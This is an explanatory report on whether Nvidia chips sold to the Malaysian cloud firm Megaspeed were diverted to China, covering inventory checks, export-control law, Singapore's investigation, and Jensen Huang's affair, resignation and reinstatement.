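In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. It also said it had asked the American government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told it did not. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed by then, whichever of the two dates for the ban is correct.

The government reportedly told Nvidia that it did not have to stop selling to Megaspeed, which is consistent with Nvidia's ban being voluntary. Officials could truthfully say this because Megaspeed was not on the Entity List in 2025. The answer did not clear Megaspeed of diversion, since officials might say the same about any customer still under investigation.

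The inventory result is harder to reconcile with Huang's testimony. If Megaspeed kept some boxes closed, Nvidia could not know in November what was in them unless someone had since opened them. If someone had, and had found the right servers, the reason Huang gave for the ban no longer applied. Yet Nvidia said in November 2026 that the ban was still in force. Nvidia may have counted closed boxes by their labels, in which case "everything" included equipment its staff had not seen. Or it may have had other reasons for the ban, such as the open government inquiry.

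A month later Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it had found. Megaspeed could plausibly have had servers in storage, because it was buying them quickly and was still arranging data-centre space in the summer of 2025. But if Nvidia had to look in more warehouses in December, its checks were incomplete when it reported the November result.

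Bloomberg found two further problems with what Nvidia told American officials. Nvidia's count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. Nvidia also said it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware.

#### The count that was 50,000 short

Nvidia left 50,000 chips out of the count it gave to officials, which does not mean that the chips were missing. But if Nvidia's staff used the same incomplete count for their inspections, they could have found every chip on their list and still not known where the other 50,000 were.

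The error was large relative to Megaspeed's total purchases. Bloomberg counted about 136,000 GPUs in customs data. If Bloomberg compared Nvidia's figure with that total, Nvidia had counted about 86,000 and left out more than a third. Timing may explain some of the gap, since Megaspeed imported more than 17,500 chips in November 2025 and Nvidia may have given officials its count before they arrived. That would still leave more than 32,000 unexplained.

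At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, accused Huang of lying when he said that he had counted all of Megaspeed's chips. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) includes a transcript of her remarks. If Bloomberg is right about the 50,000, Nvidia had not counted every chip when it reported to Washington. That would not show that Huang lied, since he may have relied on what his staff told him.

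#### The two operators without Megaspeed hardware

Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on the two operators. One possible explanation is that Megaspeed moved its machines out after Nvidia's visit. Another is that Nvidia went to check and found none. An operator may also know its tenant by another name. Malaysia's trade ministry says that Speedmatrix imports its own servers and AI chips for use at data centres it rents (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*), so a landlord that dealt only with Speedmatrix might honestly say that it had no Megaspeed hardware.

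The list of eight operators shows where Nvidia says it went, but not how much of Megaspeed's hardware it found. Nvidia could settle the question by giving the date of each visit and the number of chips its staff saw.

#### How much a visit can establish

To verify a customer's stock, a supplier needs a complete list of what the customer bought, preferably with serial numbers. Its staff then have to check the machines' serial numbers at every data centre and warehouse, within a short period, or the customer could show them the same servers twice. Even a perfect count only establishes where the chips were on the day they were counted. Nvidia's list was incomplete, and according to Huang, its staff could not open some of the boxes.

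Teter indicated in testimony that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. It is unclear from the committee's summary whether this had happened or whether a questioner had posed it as a hypothetical.

Fifty chips is less than one GB300 rack and less than 0.1% of the Blackwell chips that Bloomberg found Megaspeed had imported. Clerical error can easily put an inventory of tens of thousands of items off by that much, but Nvidia's count for officials was off by about 50,000. Still, 50 chips would cost about $2.2 million at the price Megaspeed was paying, and a smuggler moving chips in small batches could stay below a 50-chip threshold each time.

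Malaysian officials also visited data centres that Speedmatrix occupied, but their visits do not confirm Nvidia's findings. The trade ministry describes the visits as routine monitoring. According to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), the ministry says it never cleared either company and is working with customs to find out whether any chips the two companies imported later left the country.

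Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead what it calls a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and to verify its export compliance, CNA reports. The firm should have better access than Nvidia had because it is working for the owner of the machines, but that owner has a strong interest in the result, so outsiders will want to compare the census with the hardware partners' sales records. The count will probably be harder now than it would have been in 2025, because Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant, which means many of its servers may have to move.

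Nvidia kept defending its checks until shortly before Huang resigned. In late October 2026, it told the New York Times that it had investigated and debunked the claims of diversion, according to EconoTimes. Huang told Bloomberg on 29 October that Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed was "normal and not unusual". But by then Nvidia had been refusing for at least a year to sell to Megaspeed, which had bought billions of dollars' worth of its products.

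In December, Huang took a narrower position in his written testimony to the Senate, saying, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." That could be true even if the inspections missed something, because it describes only what he believed. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he also accepted that other people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

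### The GB300 chips that arrived in November 2025

Bloomberg found at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in Malaysian trade records. They arrived five months after the ban if the government's date for it is right, or one month after if Teter's is. They were probably part of the order for 17,928 chips that Speedmatrix had placed with Aivres in July, since the price was about $44,850 a chip in both cases.

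The two prices differ by about $10, and rounding in the published totals could move either of them by almost $30. The quantity imported was about 98% of the quantity ordered. The timing also fits, because the matching agreement with Apex had a delivery deadline of 28 February 2026.

The matching prices do not prove that this was one order. Aivres may have charged Megaspeed the same price for another batch, or charged it to every customer that bought on a similar scale. The prices also match only if the $136 million of components in the July order are left out, which is reasonable if customs recorded them separately. The two quantities differ by 384 chips, which could have arrived in another month or under another description.

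The imported chips would fill 243 racks of 72 chips each, with 48 left over. GB300 racks are built from trays of four GPUs, so the leftover chips would fill exactly 12 trays. Megaspeed may have received some racks in parts, or the trade records may be missing a few trays, which Bloomberg's "at least" allows for.

The import did not itself break American law unless Megaspeed had its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, which investigators have not publicly established.

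### What Nvidia's ban could stop

The ban stopped Nvidia from selling new chips directly to Megaspeed, but it had a limited effect because Megaspeed bought mainly from hardware partners. Once a partner has paid for its chips, it owns them, and Nvidia cannot simply take them back. Nvidia can ask the partner not to deliver to a particular customer and threaten to withhold future supplies if it does, which is a serious threat to a company whose business depends on Nvidia servers.

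But a partner can enforce the ban only if it knows about it. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server manufacturers that it had blocked sales to Megaspeed. If Nvidia did not tell Aivres, Aivres had no reason to think that its supplier objected to the July order or the November delivery. This is the simplest explanation for how Megaspeed received more than 17,500 of Nvidia's newest chips while on the no-sell list.

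Aivres is less likely to have been merely clearing old stock, because Nvidia began production shipments of the GB300 around the middle of 2025 and Aivres could not have had many by June. If the ban dates from June, Nvidia probably supplied most of these chips to Aivres after deciding not to supply Megaspeed, though it may not have known who the final buyer was. If the ban dates from October, many of the chips could have left Nvidia before Teter acted, and the November import would be easier to explain.

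Huang described the same weakness to the Senate in general terms, saying that "along the path there are sources of leakages" in the supply chain. He testified that Nvidia needed to work with the government to close them and that it had deployed technology to help detect smuggling. But the November delivery may not have involved a leak of that kind, since Aivres may have been openly filling an order for a customer that Nvidia had privately decided to refuse.

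After the ban, Megaspeed could still earn rent from the servers it already had, because the Commerce Department has allowed Nvidia to send spare parts that keep them running. Supplying the parts may also have helped Nvidia keep track of the hardware, if it asked for the serial number of each failed part before replacing it, as manufacturers commonly do.

It also means Nvidia and Commerce were in contact about shipments to Megaspeed after the ban began. Huang could not tell the Senate when Nvidia had informed the department of its decision, but the correspondence about spare parts should help establish the latest possible date.

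Nvidia could have prevented more deliveries by refusing to supply any hardware partner that sold to Megaspeed. More than a year after the GB300 chips reached Malaysia, Nvidia says it has no plans to supply Aivres.

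## The evidence on whether Megaspeed's chips went to China

No one has publicly traced any GPU bought by Megaspeed to an address in China. The closest public evidence is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in Shanghai, which its manufacturer says it shipped to an unnamed customer in Malaysia. Nvidia's legal exposure depends partly on whether that customer was Megaspeed, and on what happened to the tens of thousands of chips that Megaspeed imported.

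### What was illegal at the time

News reports often conflate shipping chips to China, renting chips located outside China to Chinese customers, and lying about where servers are going. The law treated these very differently while Megaspeed was buying its chips.

Sending the most capable GPUs to China without an American licence was illegal throughout the period. For some older models, legality depends on the date, because Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 in China until late 2023. Blackwell chips have always needed a licence, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

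Renting the same GPU to a Chinese company from a data centre in Malaysia was generally legal. BIS narrowed this a little on 13 May 2025, when it warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud company would use the chips to train AI models for a Chinese customer and that the models were meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Most of the solid evidence about Megaspeed's Chinese business, including its contracts with Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, is evidence of renting.

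A false declaration can be a crime even if no chip reaches China. A buyer who tells a supplier that servers will stay in Malaysia, while planning to send them elsewhere, may have committed fraud in Singapore. American law also forbids false statements in export paperwork.

### The Blackwell rack in Shanghai

In 2025 the main public reason for suspicion was Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported far more Nvidia hardware than data on its usage could account for. Nvidia said the chips were in storage, which could also explain the difference. The loan papers that reporters found in November 2026 are better evidence because they place specific machines in China.

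A company called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a GB300 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank. The loan papers listed the rack's serial number and its location, a data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Bloomberg's reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte had built the rack, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026).

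Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack. Three days later, at a press conference on 30 November, it said it had traced the serial number to a shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The company said the rack was never supposed to be in Shanghai and that it could not explain how the rack got there, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026).

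The matching serial number is strong evidence that a banned rack reached China. A borrower might invent collateral to get a loan, but would be unlikely to invent a serial number that matched a real shipment. Someone could have copied the number from a rack that is still in Malaysia, though Gigabyte has not suggested that.

The evidence that the rack came from Megaspeed is much weaker. Gigabyte would not say whether Megaspeed was a customer, but shipping records reviewed by Reuters show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers that included a Gigabyte unit. Shuoyao acknowledges dealing with Megaspeed but calls the relationship "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

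Megaspeed's known order for GB300 racks went to Aivres, so a Gigabyte rack was probably not part of it. Gigabyte servers have also reached China by other routes. In April 2024 Reuters found that local resellers had sold Chinese organisations Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. It could not establish whether the resellers had acquired the servers before the US tightened its rules.

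Gigabyte called the rack a sample machine and said it had obtained American export permission before shipping it, according to DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026). American rules did not ordinarily require a licence for a Malaysian buyer, so it is unclear what permission Gigabyte meant. If it was a licence, BIS should already have the customer's name from the application, yet Gigabyte said on 30 November that no American official had contacted it.

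One rack holds about 0.1% of the Blackwell chips that Megaspeed is known to have imported, so it is little guide to the scale of any diversion. There may be more equipment than that one rack. The $14 million loan was over four times the $3.23 million that Megaspeed paid Aivres for each GB300 module, which suggests that Shuoyao pledged other equipment or that the rack was worth far more in Shanghai. Gigabyte also believes it later sent the same Malaysian customer further shipments in small quantities.

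Jensen Huang once claimed that these systems were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack is about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, but freight companies routinely carry heavier cargo, and a smuggler could take the rack apart.

Another company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. It also listed 32 servers with H200 chips. Kezhan's parent is based in Tokyo, and its filing shows that several unrelated businesses may have put equipment in this data centre.

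### The older servers at the same site

Reuters had found a larger set of machines two days before Bloomberg's report. A credit registry run by China's central bank listed up to 764 AI servers and modules worth $270 million, according to The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). Century Litong, a Chinese server rental company and Nvidia preferred cloud partner, leased up to 512 of them in five deals between May and December 2024. Four of the deals listed equipment at the Yangtze River Delta site. The papers for an April 2026 loan to Wuhu Century Longteng cover the other 252 but do not give their location.

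The records do not establish that the servers held banned chips, or show when or how they entered China. But one entry describes 128 servers with eight GPUs each and a combined computing power of 989 petaflops, or about 966 teraflops (trillion calculations a second) per GPU. That is close to Nvidia's published speed of 989 teraflops for the H100, H200 and H800 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, and far above the roughly 148 teraflops of the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rules.

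These servers therefore probably held H100, H200 or H800 chips. Someone could have lawfully imported H800s into China before late 2023 and leased them out the next year, but sending H100s or H200s there after the October 2022 rules took effect required a licence.

The prices show why someone might divert servers, though they are not enough to identify the chips. The 512 servers had an average declared value of about $390,000, and those in the 989-petaflop deal were valued at up to $450,000. Megaspeed was paying Aivres about $244,000 for an H100 or H200 server. The Chinese figures may include other equipment, or borrowers may have overstated the value of their collateral. But if the figures are close to market prices, a server was worth at least $145,000 more in Shanghai than it cost Megaspeed.

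The site may also hold many more GPUs than the leases show. A separate inventory lists more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 cards, which connect servers into a network. Large AI clusters often have one such card per GPU. At that ratio, 512 servers with eight GPUs each would need only 4,096 cards.

Alice Huang is connected to these companies through her family. Reuters found corporate records linking Century Litong, Century Longteng and Century Huatong, the gaming company that developed the site, to her sister, Huang Yu, and her husband, Kang Wei. Reuters could not reach any of the three for comment. The manufacturer Lettall Electronic had taken full control of Century Litong by mid-2024, before most of the leases. Family ties to a data centre's backers are a reason to investigate where its servers came from, but they are not evidence that the servers came from Megaspeed.

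An arm of AVIC, a Chinese state-backed aviation and defence group, financed 128 of the leased servers, worth $57 million. Leasing arms of large state groups finance all kinds of equipment, so the financing does not show that the servers had a military use. AVIC, Century Litong and Nvidia did not respond to Reuters.

### Singapore's investigation

Singapore's police and customs service opened an investigation in February 2025 into several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that companies under investigation bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police are investigating whether the servers then went to another destination, "contrary to declarations made in Singapore". The ministry does not say how many of the servers were Megaspeed's.

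Singapore began this inquiry on its own initiative. The ministry says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when BIS carried out an end-use check with Alice Huang present. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport so that she would remain available.

She was without her passport for just over eight months, until 26 February 2026. The ministry mentions no arrest or time in custody, although some accounts say she was detained.

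In February 2026 the police, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, found insufficient evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed, and barred her from returning. The finding about the declarations applies only to her, and the police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

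The investigation depends heavily on foreign records. Declarations made in Singapore cannot show by themselves whether a server later left Malaysia, so the police asked for information from the countries the servers came from and went to. They have asked the US Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025 for help with Super Micro, and say they have received little. American investigators are also looking into Megaspeed, so it is odd that the two sides have not shared more. The Justice Department may be protecting its own criminal case.

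Even a conviction might not prove that chips went to China. It could show that a buyer lied about servers that went to a third country, or that the servers stayed in Malaysia but went to a different user. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed the day after the American blacklisting that the investigation would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

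### Megaspeed's denial and the wording of the blacklisting

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it cooperated with American inspections. The ministry's account gives some support to the claim of cooperation, since it calls the June 2025 check voluntary. BIS has not published its findings. The check probably took place at least partly in Singapore, because the police interviewed Alice Huang there the same day. Most of the known servers were in Malaysia. The check also came before Gigabyte shipped the rack and before Megaspeed imported its GB300 chips, so it cannot show what happened to either.

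CNA reported that Megaspeed has commissioned an American law firm to conduct a census of GPUs. The census could be much more informative if the firm publishes serial numbers, since Gigabyte could then check whether the Shanghai rack had ever been in Megaspeed's inventory. A total alone would be less useful, because Megaspeed could have replaced missing machines with others.

The American government has not publicly concluded that Megaspeed diverted chips either. The News International says American authorities allege that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, but the rule that put the company on the Entity List refers to a "significant risk" of diversion. BIS can list a company if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted, is acting, or poses a significant risk of acting against American security or foreign-policy interests, and here it relied on the risk.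 It may have lacked proof of diversion, or it may have avoided accusing the company while prosecutors were still working.

Jensen Huang testified that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also told senators he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to any buyer it thought was sending them to China or would send them there, IANS reports. Senator Warren cited the reports from Shanghai and accused him of misleading the public about the risk of American chips reaching China's military.

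### What Nvidia would have to have known

A company that exports a chip without a required licence can face a civil penalty even if it did not know it needed one. This could matter for the small amount of hardware Nvidia supplied directly to Megaspeed, if investigators establish that Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China. It matters less for the main sales, because Nvidia sold those chips to Aivres, an American company, and Aivres exported the servers.

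To hold Nvidia liable for a diversion by Megaspeed, the government would ordinarily have to prove that a violation took place and that Nvidia knew of it. BIS's Export Administration Regulations forbid anyone to sell, transport, finance or service a controlled item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of a violation. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them, so Nvidia could not protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask questions. Carelessness alone is generally not enough to establish knowledge.

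The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. For the GB300 chips that Megaspeed imported for $787 million in November 2025, that would be almost $1.6 billion, although Nvidia's own sale to the server maker would have been smaller. A criminal conviction can put an individual in prison for up to 20 years, but it requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

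If Nvidia learned only after a sale that a machine had been diverted, the sale would not be a knowing violation, but Nvidia could still break the law by knowingly servicing the diverted machine.

Warning signs appeared before Nvidia stopped selling. Megaspeed had been a video game business until 2023, and its main supplier was a subsidiary of a blacklisted Chinese company. Teter testified that American authorities had sought records about Megaspeed since late 2024. On 13 May 2025, BIS issued guidance telling exporters to be wary of customers that had not received advanced chips before the October 2022 controls. Megaspeed fit that description, but so did many honest cloud companies that started during the AI boom. The guidance also came late, since Megaspeed had made most of its purchases in the preceding six weeks.

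The clearest warning in the public record is that Megaspeed apparently refused to open some boxes, and Nvidia responded by halting sales. Nvidia's staff had also reported finding no evidence of diversion, so it would be hard to show that Nvidia knew of any when it made the earlier sales.

The November 2025 delivery is a greater risk. By then Nvidia had probably cut off Megaspeed, but it may not have told the server makers. If Nvidia employees supplied chips to Aivres knowing that the chips were for Megaspeed, prosecutors could argue that Nvidia had disregarded its own suspicions. A court can attribute what employees know to their company, so Huang's personal belief would not settle the matter. Prosecutors would still have to prove a violation, and there is no public evidence that those chips left Malaysia.

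Nvidia's internal messages would be the best evidence of what its staff knew, and none are public. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve its records and correspondence.

### Whether anyone has been charged

The American inquiry had produced no public charges or court filings by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker. Prosecutors can keep an indictment sealed, so this does not rule out a case that is not yet public.

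Singapore charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026 with offences that include fraud by false representation in the purchase of servers. Each offence carries a prison term of up to 20 years. The ministry does not name the defendants or say that their cases involve Megaspeed, which it lists separately as still under investigation. None of the six other people in the Megaspeed inquiry has been in Singapore since it began, so prosecutors may struggle to bring them to court even with enough evidence to charge them.

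## The affair, Huang's resignation and his return

Jensen Huang has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang that lasted more than a year. During that time Megaspeed bought most of its Nvidia hardware, and American officials were already investigating whether the hardware was going to China. He says he did not believe she was a spy. Nvidia's board expressed confidence in him on 8 November 2026 but accepted his resignation on 11 November. It ruled out his return on 17 November, then reinstated him on 23 November, before its own investigation had finished.

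### What Huang has admitted

In an email to employees on 8 November, which [company] published, [CEO] wrote that he had been unfaithful to his wife. He also mentioned the "national security concerns raised in news reports" and promised to cooperate with the board's investigation, but did not say whether the reports were true.

Jensen Huang gave more detail under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said his affair with Alice Huang started in late 2024 and ended in early 2026, "something like that" (Bomey and Curi, 2026, *Jensen Huang testimony*). He also said he first learned of the American investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 (NPR, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). If he has both dates right, he knew by the end of 2024, the year the affair began, that officials were investigating the company Alice Huang helped run.

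The affair continued after Nvidia stopped doing business with her company, Megaspeed, in June or October 2025. It also continued after she left the company, if Megaspeed is right that she left on 30 August. By then, Singapore's police had held her passport since June.

Jensen Huang could say much less about Nvidia's dealings with Alice Huang. He told two House committees on 1 December that he did not recall or know what due diligence Nvidia had done on Megaspeed or on her, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors* (Bower, 2026) reports that the committees' chairmen counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" in the transcript, or about one every five minutes of the almost 12-hour interview. Lawyers routinely tell witnesses not to guess under oath, so the count by itself is weak evidence of evasion. But few people at Nvidia had more reason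 than Jensen Huang to ask whether the company had vetted her.

Huang did tell senators that she had asked for a meeting with Nvidia to discuss "things she's interested in", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang testimony live updates* (2026). Such a request is normal from an executive of a large customer, but it becomes a problem if the staff who receive it know or suspect that she is close to their chief executive.

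According to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026), The New York Times also reported on 11 November that Huang had had a relationship with an Nvidia vice president who reported directly to him. That report has no known connection with Megaspeed, but it still concerns the board because a chief executive influences the pay and promotion of the people who report to him.

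### The spying allegation

The allegation against Alice Huang comes from American officials, most of them unnamed, and no agency has published its evidence. Some journalists have stated it more strongly than others. When the story broke on 29 October, Free Press Journal's *Alice Huang, Close Friend Of Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* reported that American intelligence agencies had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. On 7 November, *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that China's equivalent of the CIA had recruited her. By December, the only claim NPR attributed to American officials was that she had been in contact with a Chinese spy agency.

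Saying that someone had contact with an intelligence officer is a much weaker claim than saying they were recruited. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so someone doing large-scale business in China may well deal with an intelligence officer without being an agent. Even an agent may have had instructions unrelated to Nvidia.

Beijing rejects the allegation. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not concluded that she was a spy. An intelligence agency could still have reached that conclusion using evidence that prosecutors could not use in court. President Trump told reporters four days later, "I don't know that she is a spy." Free Press Journal reported that American officials briefed Trump on the findings before the story broke. If they did, either the briefing was less conclusive than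 the press has suggested or it did not convince him.

According to Bomey and Curi, Huang testified that he had not thought she was a spy or an intelligence asset and that the government had never given him a defensive briefing about her. In a defensive briefing, officials, usually from the FBI, warn someone that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them. If Huang is right, the agencies that suspected her did not warn her most obvious target.

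Huang's testimony to the House is harder to believe. Bomey and Curi report that, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he said he was not aware that Chinese intelligence was interested in Nvidia's chips and was not familiar with their defence uses. Those uses are the main reason for the export controls he has spent years arguing against.

### Why the relationship concerned the board

A chief executive who is romantically involved with a customer's executive has a conflict of interest, even if he never acts on it. Nvidia's customers often want more chips than it can supply, so he could greatly benefit her company by giving it priority. He could also weaken Nvidia's checks on her company or warn her about them in advance.

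There is no public evidence that Huang did any of this, and some of the chronology favours him. Nvidia made Megaspeed a Cloud Partner in November 2023, about a year before the affair began by his account. By mid-2024 Megaspeed was already importing servers in large quantities, which it bought mainly from Aivres, not from Nvidia. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, banned sales to Megaspeed during the affair, and the ban was still in force in November 2026.

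Teter is less sure about his reported contact with the Commerce Department's Megaspeed investigators in August 2025. When House investigators asked whether Huang had wanted him to engage with the government on Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang, he replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. That falls well short of an accusation, but it comes from Nvidia's most senior lawyer, speaking under oath about the man he works for. A company has good reasons of its own to talk to investigators looking into its customer, but Teter cannot now tell whether those were Huang's reasons.

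Boards require executives to disclose conflicts like this, and their safeguards depend on that disclosure. Nasdaq, where Nvidia's shares trade, requires listed companies to have a code of conduct that covers conflicts between personal and professional relationships. If an executive discloses one, the directors can have someone else make decisions about that customer. They can also waive the code for him, but then they have to tell shareholders.

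It is still unclear what Huang told the directors and when. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, pressed him on this and then proposed subpoenaing the board members. If the directors learned of the affair from the newspapers, Huang had kept a serious conflict of interest from them for up to two years. If they knew earlier, they would have to explain why Nvidia described his dealings with Alice Huang as ordinary business contact when the story broke.

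#### The security clearance

Huang also testified that he had a security clearance. According to Bomey and Curi, that would have required him to report a relationship with a Chinese national such as Alice Huang. He said his lawyers had told him he did not need to disclose the relationship to the government.

Federal reporting rules cover continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection or intimacy. His lawyers may have relied on something particular to his case, such as the kind of clearance he held or when he held it. It also matters when he asked them. If he sought advice in 2024, he saw early on that the relationship could be a security problem, which would make it harder to explain why he did not tell the board. Advice from November 2026 could not have guided his conduct during the affair.

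#### What an intelligence service could gain

Huang knew which products Nvidia would launch and when, which customers were short of chips, and what American officials were telling the company about future export rules. Much of that can come up in ordinary conversation, so a foreign intelligence service could learn useful information from him without obtaining a chip design. A secret affair also gives anyone who knows about it a means of blackmail, whether or not the other person is an agent.

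That second danger has largely gone, because the affair is over and public. Anything he may have told her cannot be taken back, and finding out what he told her, if anything, is presumably the hardest part of the board's investigation.

#### Huang's family and the company's answers

The Financial Times has reported on a further conflict in how Nvidia answered questions about Megaspeed. According to Barua's summary of the newspaper's account in *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return, sets up oversight committee*, Huang's daughter Madison, a senior director of product marketing, helped shape the company's public response. In spring 2025 she hired a crisis public relations firm, Heller, for the family, and the firm later began working directly for Nvidia. That autumn she reportedly kept a senior communications executive out of the internal group preparing responses on chip sales to Megaspeed.

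That season, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be, a statement that later reporting called into question. Teter, the company's top lawyer, was also in the group and could have corrected its answers. But a company is better placed to answer questions about a customer when the people drafting the answers are not related to its chief executive, and the conflict is worse if he is having an affair with someone who has run that customer.

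### From confidence to resignation in three days

On 8 November, Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors would oversee an investigation, with help from outside lawyers. The board cited "recent reporting" that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. It said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, and that it had confidence in Huang and his leadership team.

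The directors were therefore already vouching for Huang on the day they decided to investigate him. The careful phrase "no reason to believe" may have meant only that they had not looked yet, but most investors would have read it as reassurance.

Two days later the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim and his New York law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, which is best known for advising boards in takeovers and crises. Nvidia announced the hiring in a single sentence. A spokesman said Huang would have no part in choosing the lawyers but would keep running the company, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*.

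Stanciuc also describes how close some directors were to Huang, whom they were investigating. Board members had a combined 161 years of service. Harvey Jones and the venture capitalist Tench Coxe had sat on the board with Huang since 1993, the year he co-founded the company. Mark Stevens, another early investor, joined at about the same time and has been a director since, except between 2006 and 2008. Brooke Seawell, who joined in 1997, had been finance chief at Synopsys, which Jones once ran. Before the board hired Wachtell, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Stephen Neal, the lead independent director and a former head of Nvidia's law firm, would probably run the inquiry.

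Stock exchange rules class directors as independent if they are not employees and have no substantial business ties to the company, even if they have worked alongside the chief executive for thirty years. Hiring Kim, a former prosecutor from outside the company, was the obvious remedy, but Kim reports to the same directors.

The board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). Nvidia announced it the next morning. Huang gave up his posts as chief executive, president and director. Nvidia appointed Colette Kress as interim chief executive and Jones as its first chair, and said it would consider internal and external candidates for the permanent job. It thanked Huang for his "immeasurable contributions" and gave no reason for his departure.

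The New York Times published its story about the Nvidia vice president on 11 November, the same day the board accepted the resignation. The story may have been the board's final reason for accepting it, because a relationship with a direct report is a personnel matter that a board can act on without waiting for an intelligence inquiry. Or the directors may have learned more about Alice Huang. Customers were also getting nervous. Some resellers of Nvidia systems told CRN, the trade publication Martin writes for, that at least one buyer had paused a purchase because of the investigation.

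It is also unclear how voluntary the resignation was. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, assumes that the board pushed him to resign. She told Fortune that directors who kept him on could have faced personal liability for failing in their oversight or for going along with securities fraud (Rogelberg, 2026, *Trump's 'assurance' to Nvidia's board over national security*). American courts rarely punish directors for a business decision that turns out badly, but they can hold them liable for consciously ignoring signs that the company was breaking the law.

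### The board rules out his return

Huang said on 17 November that he would be honoured to come back if the board thought it best for the company, its shareholders, its employees and the United States. Barua reports that hours later, on Nvidia's quarterly earnings call, Jones told investors that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to reinstate him. Jones said the directors had full confidence in Kress while they looked for a permanent successor. The board set up the new oversight committee the same day.

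Jones ruled out a return when he could have said that the question was open until Wachtell reported, so the board had to explain an awkward change of position six days later.

Few people in the technology industry seem to have agreed with him. Elon Musk lobbied for Huang's return, and Paul Graham, founder of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in tech thought the board had made a huge mistake (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Nvidia's shares fell sharply that week. The board had no clear succession plan, according to Rogelberg, and Huang had had as many as 60 direct reports, so his job was unusually hard to hand to anyone else.

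### Trump's part in the reinstatement

Asked on 16 November whether Huang should get his job back, Trump said he "would not mind that". Mollman reports in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that Trump went further on Friday 20 November, saying he wanted Huang to "make a big apology and go back". Trump added that he had talked about Huang, whom Chinese intelligence had allegedly targeted, with China's president, Xi Jinping. By Trump's account, Xi called Huang a brilliant man.

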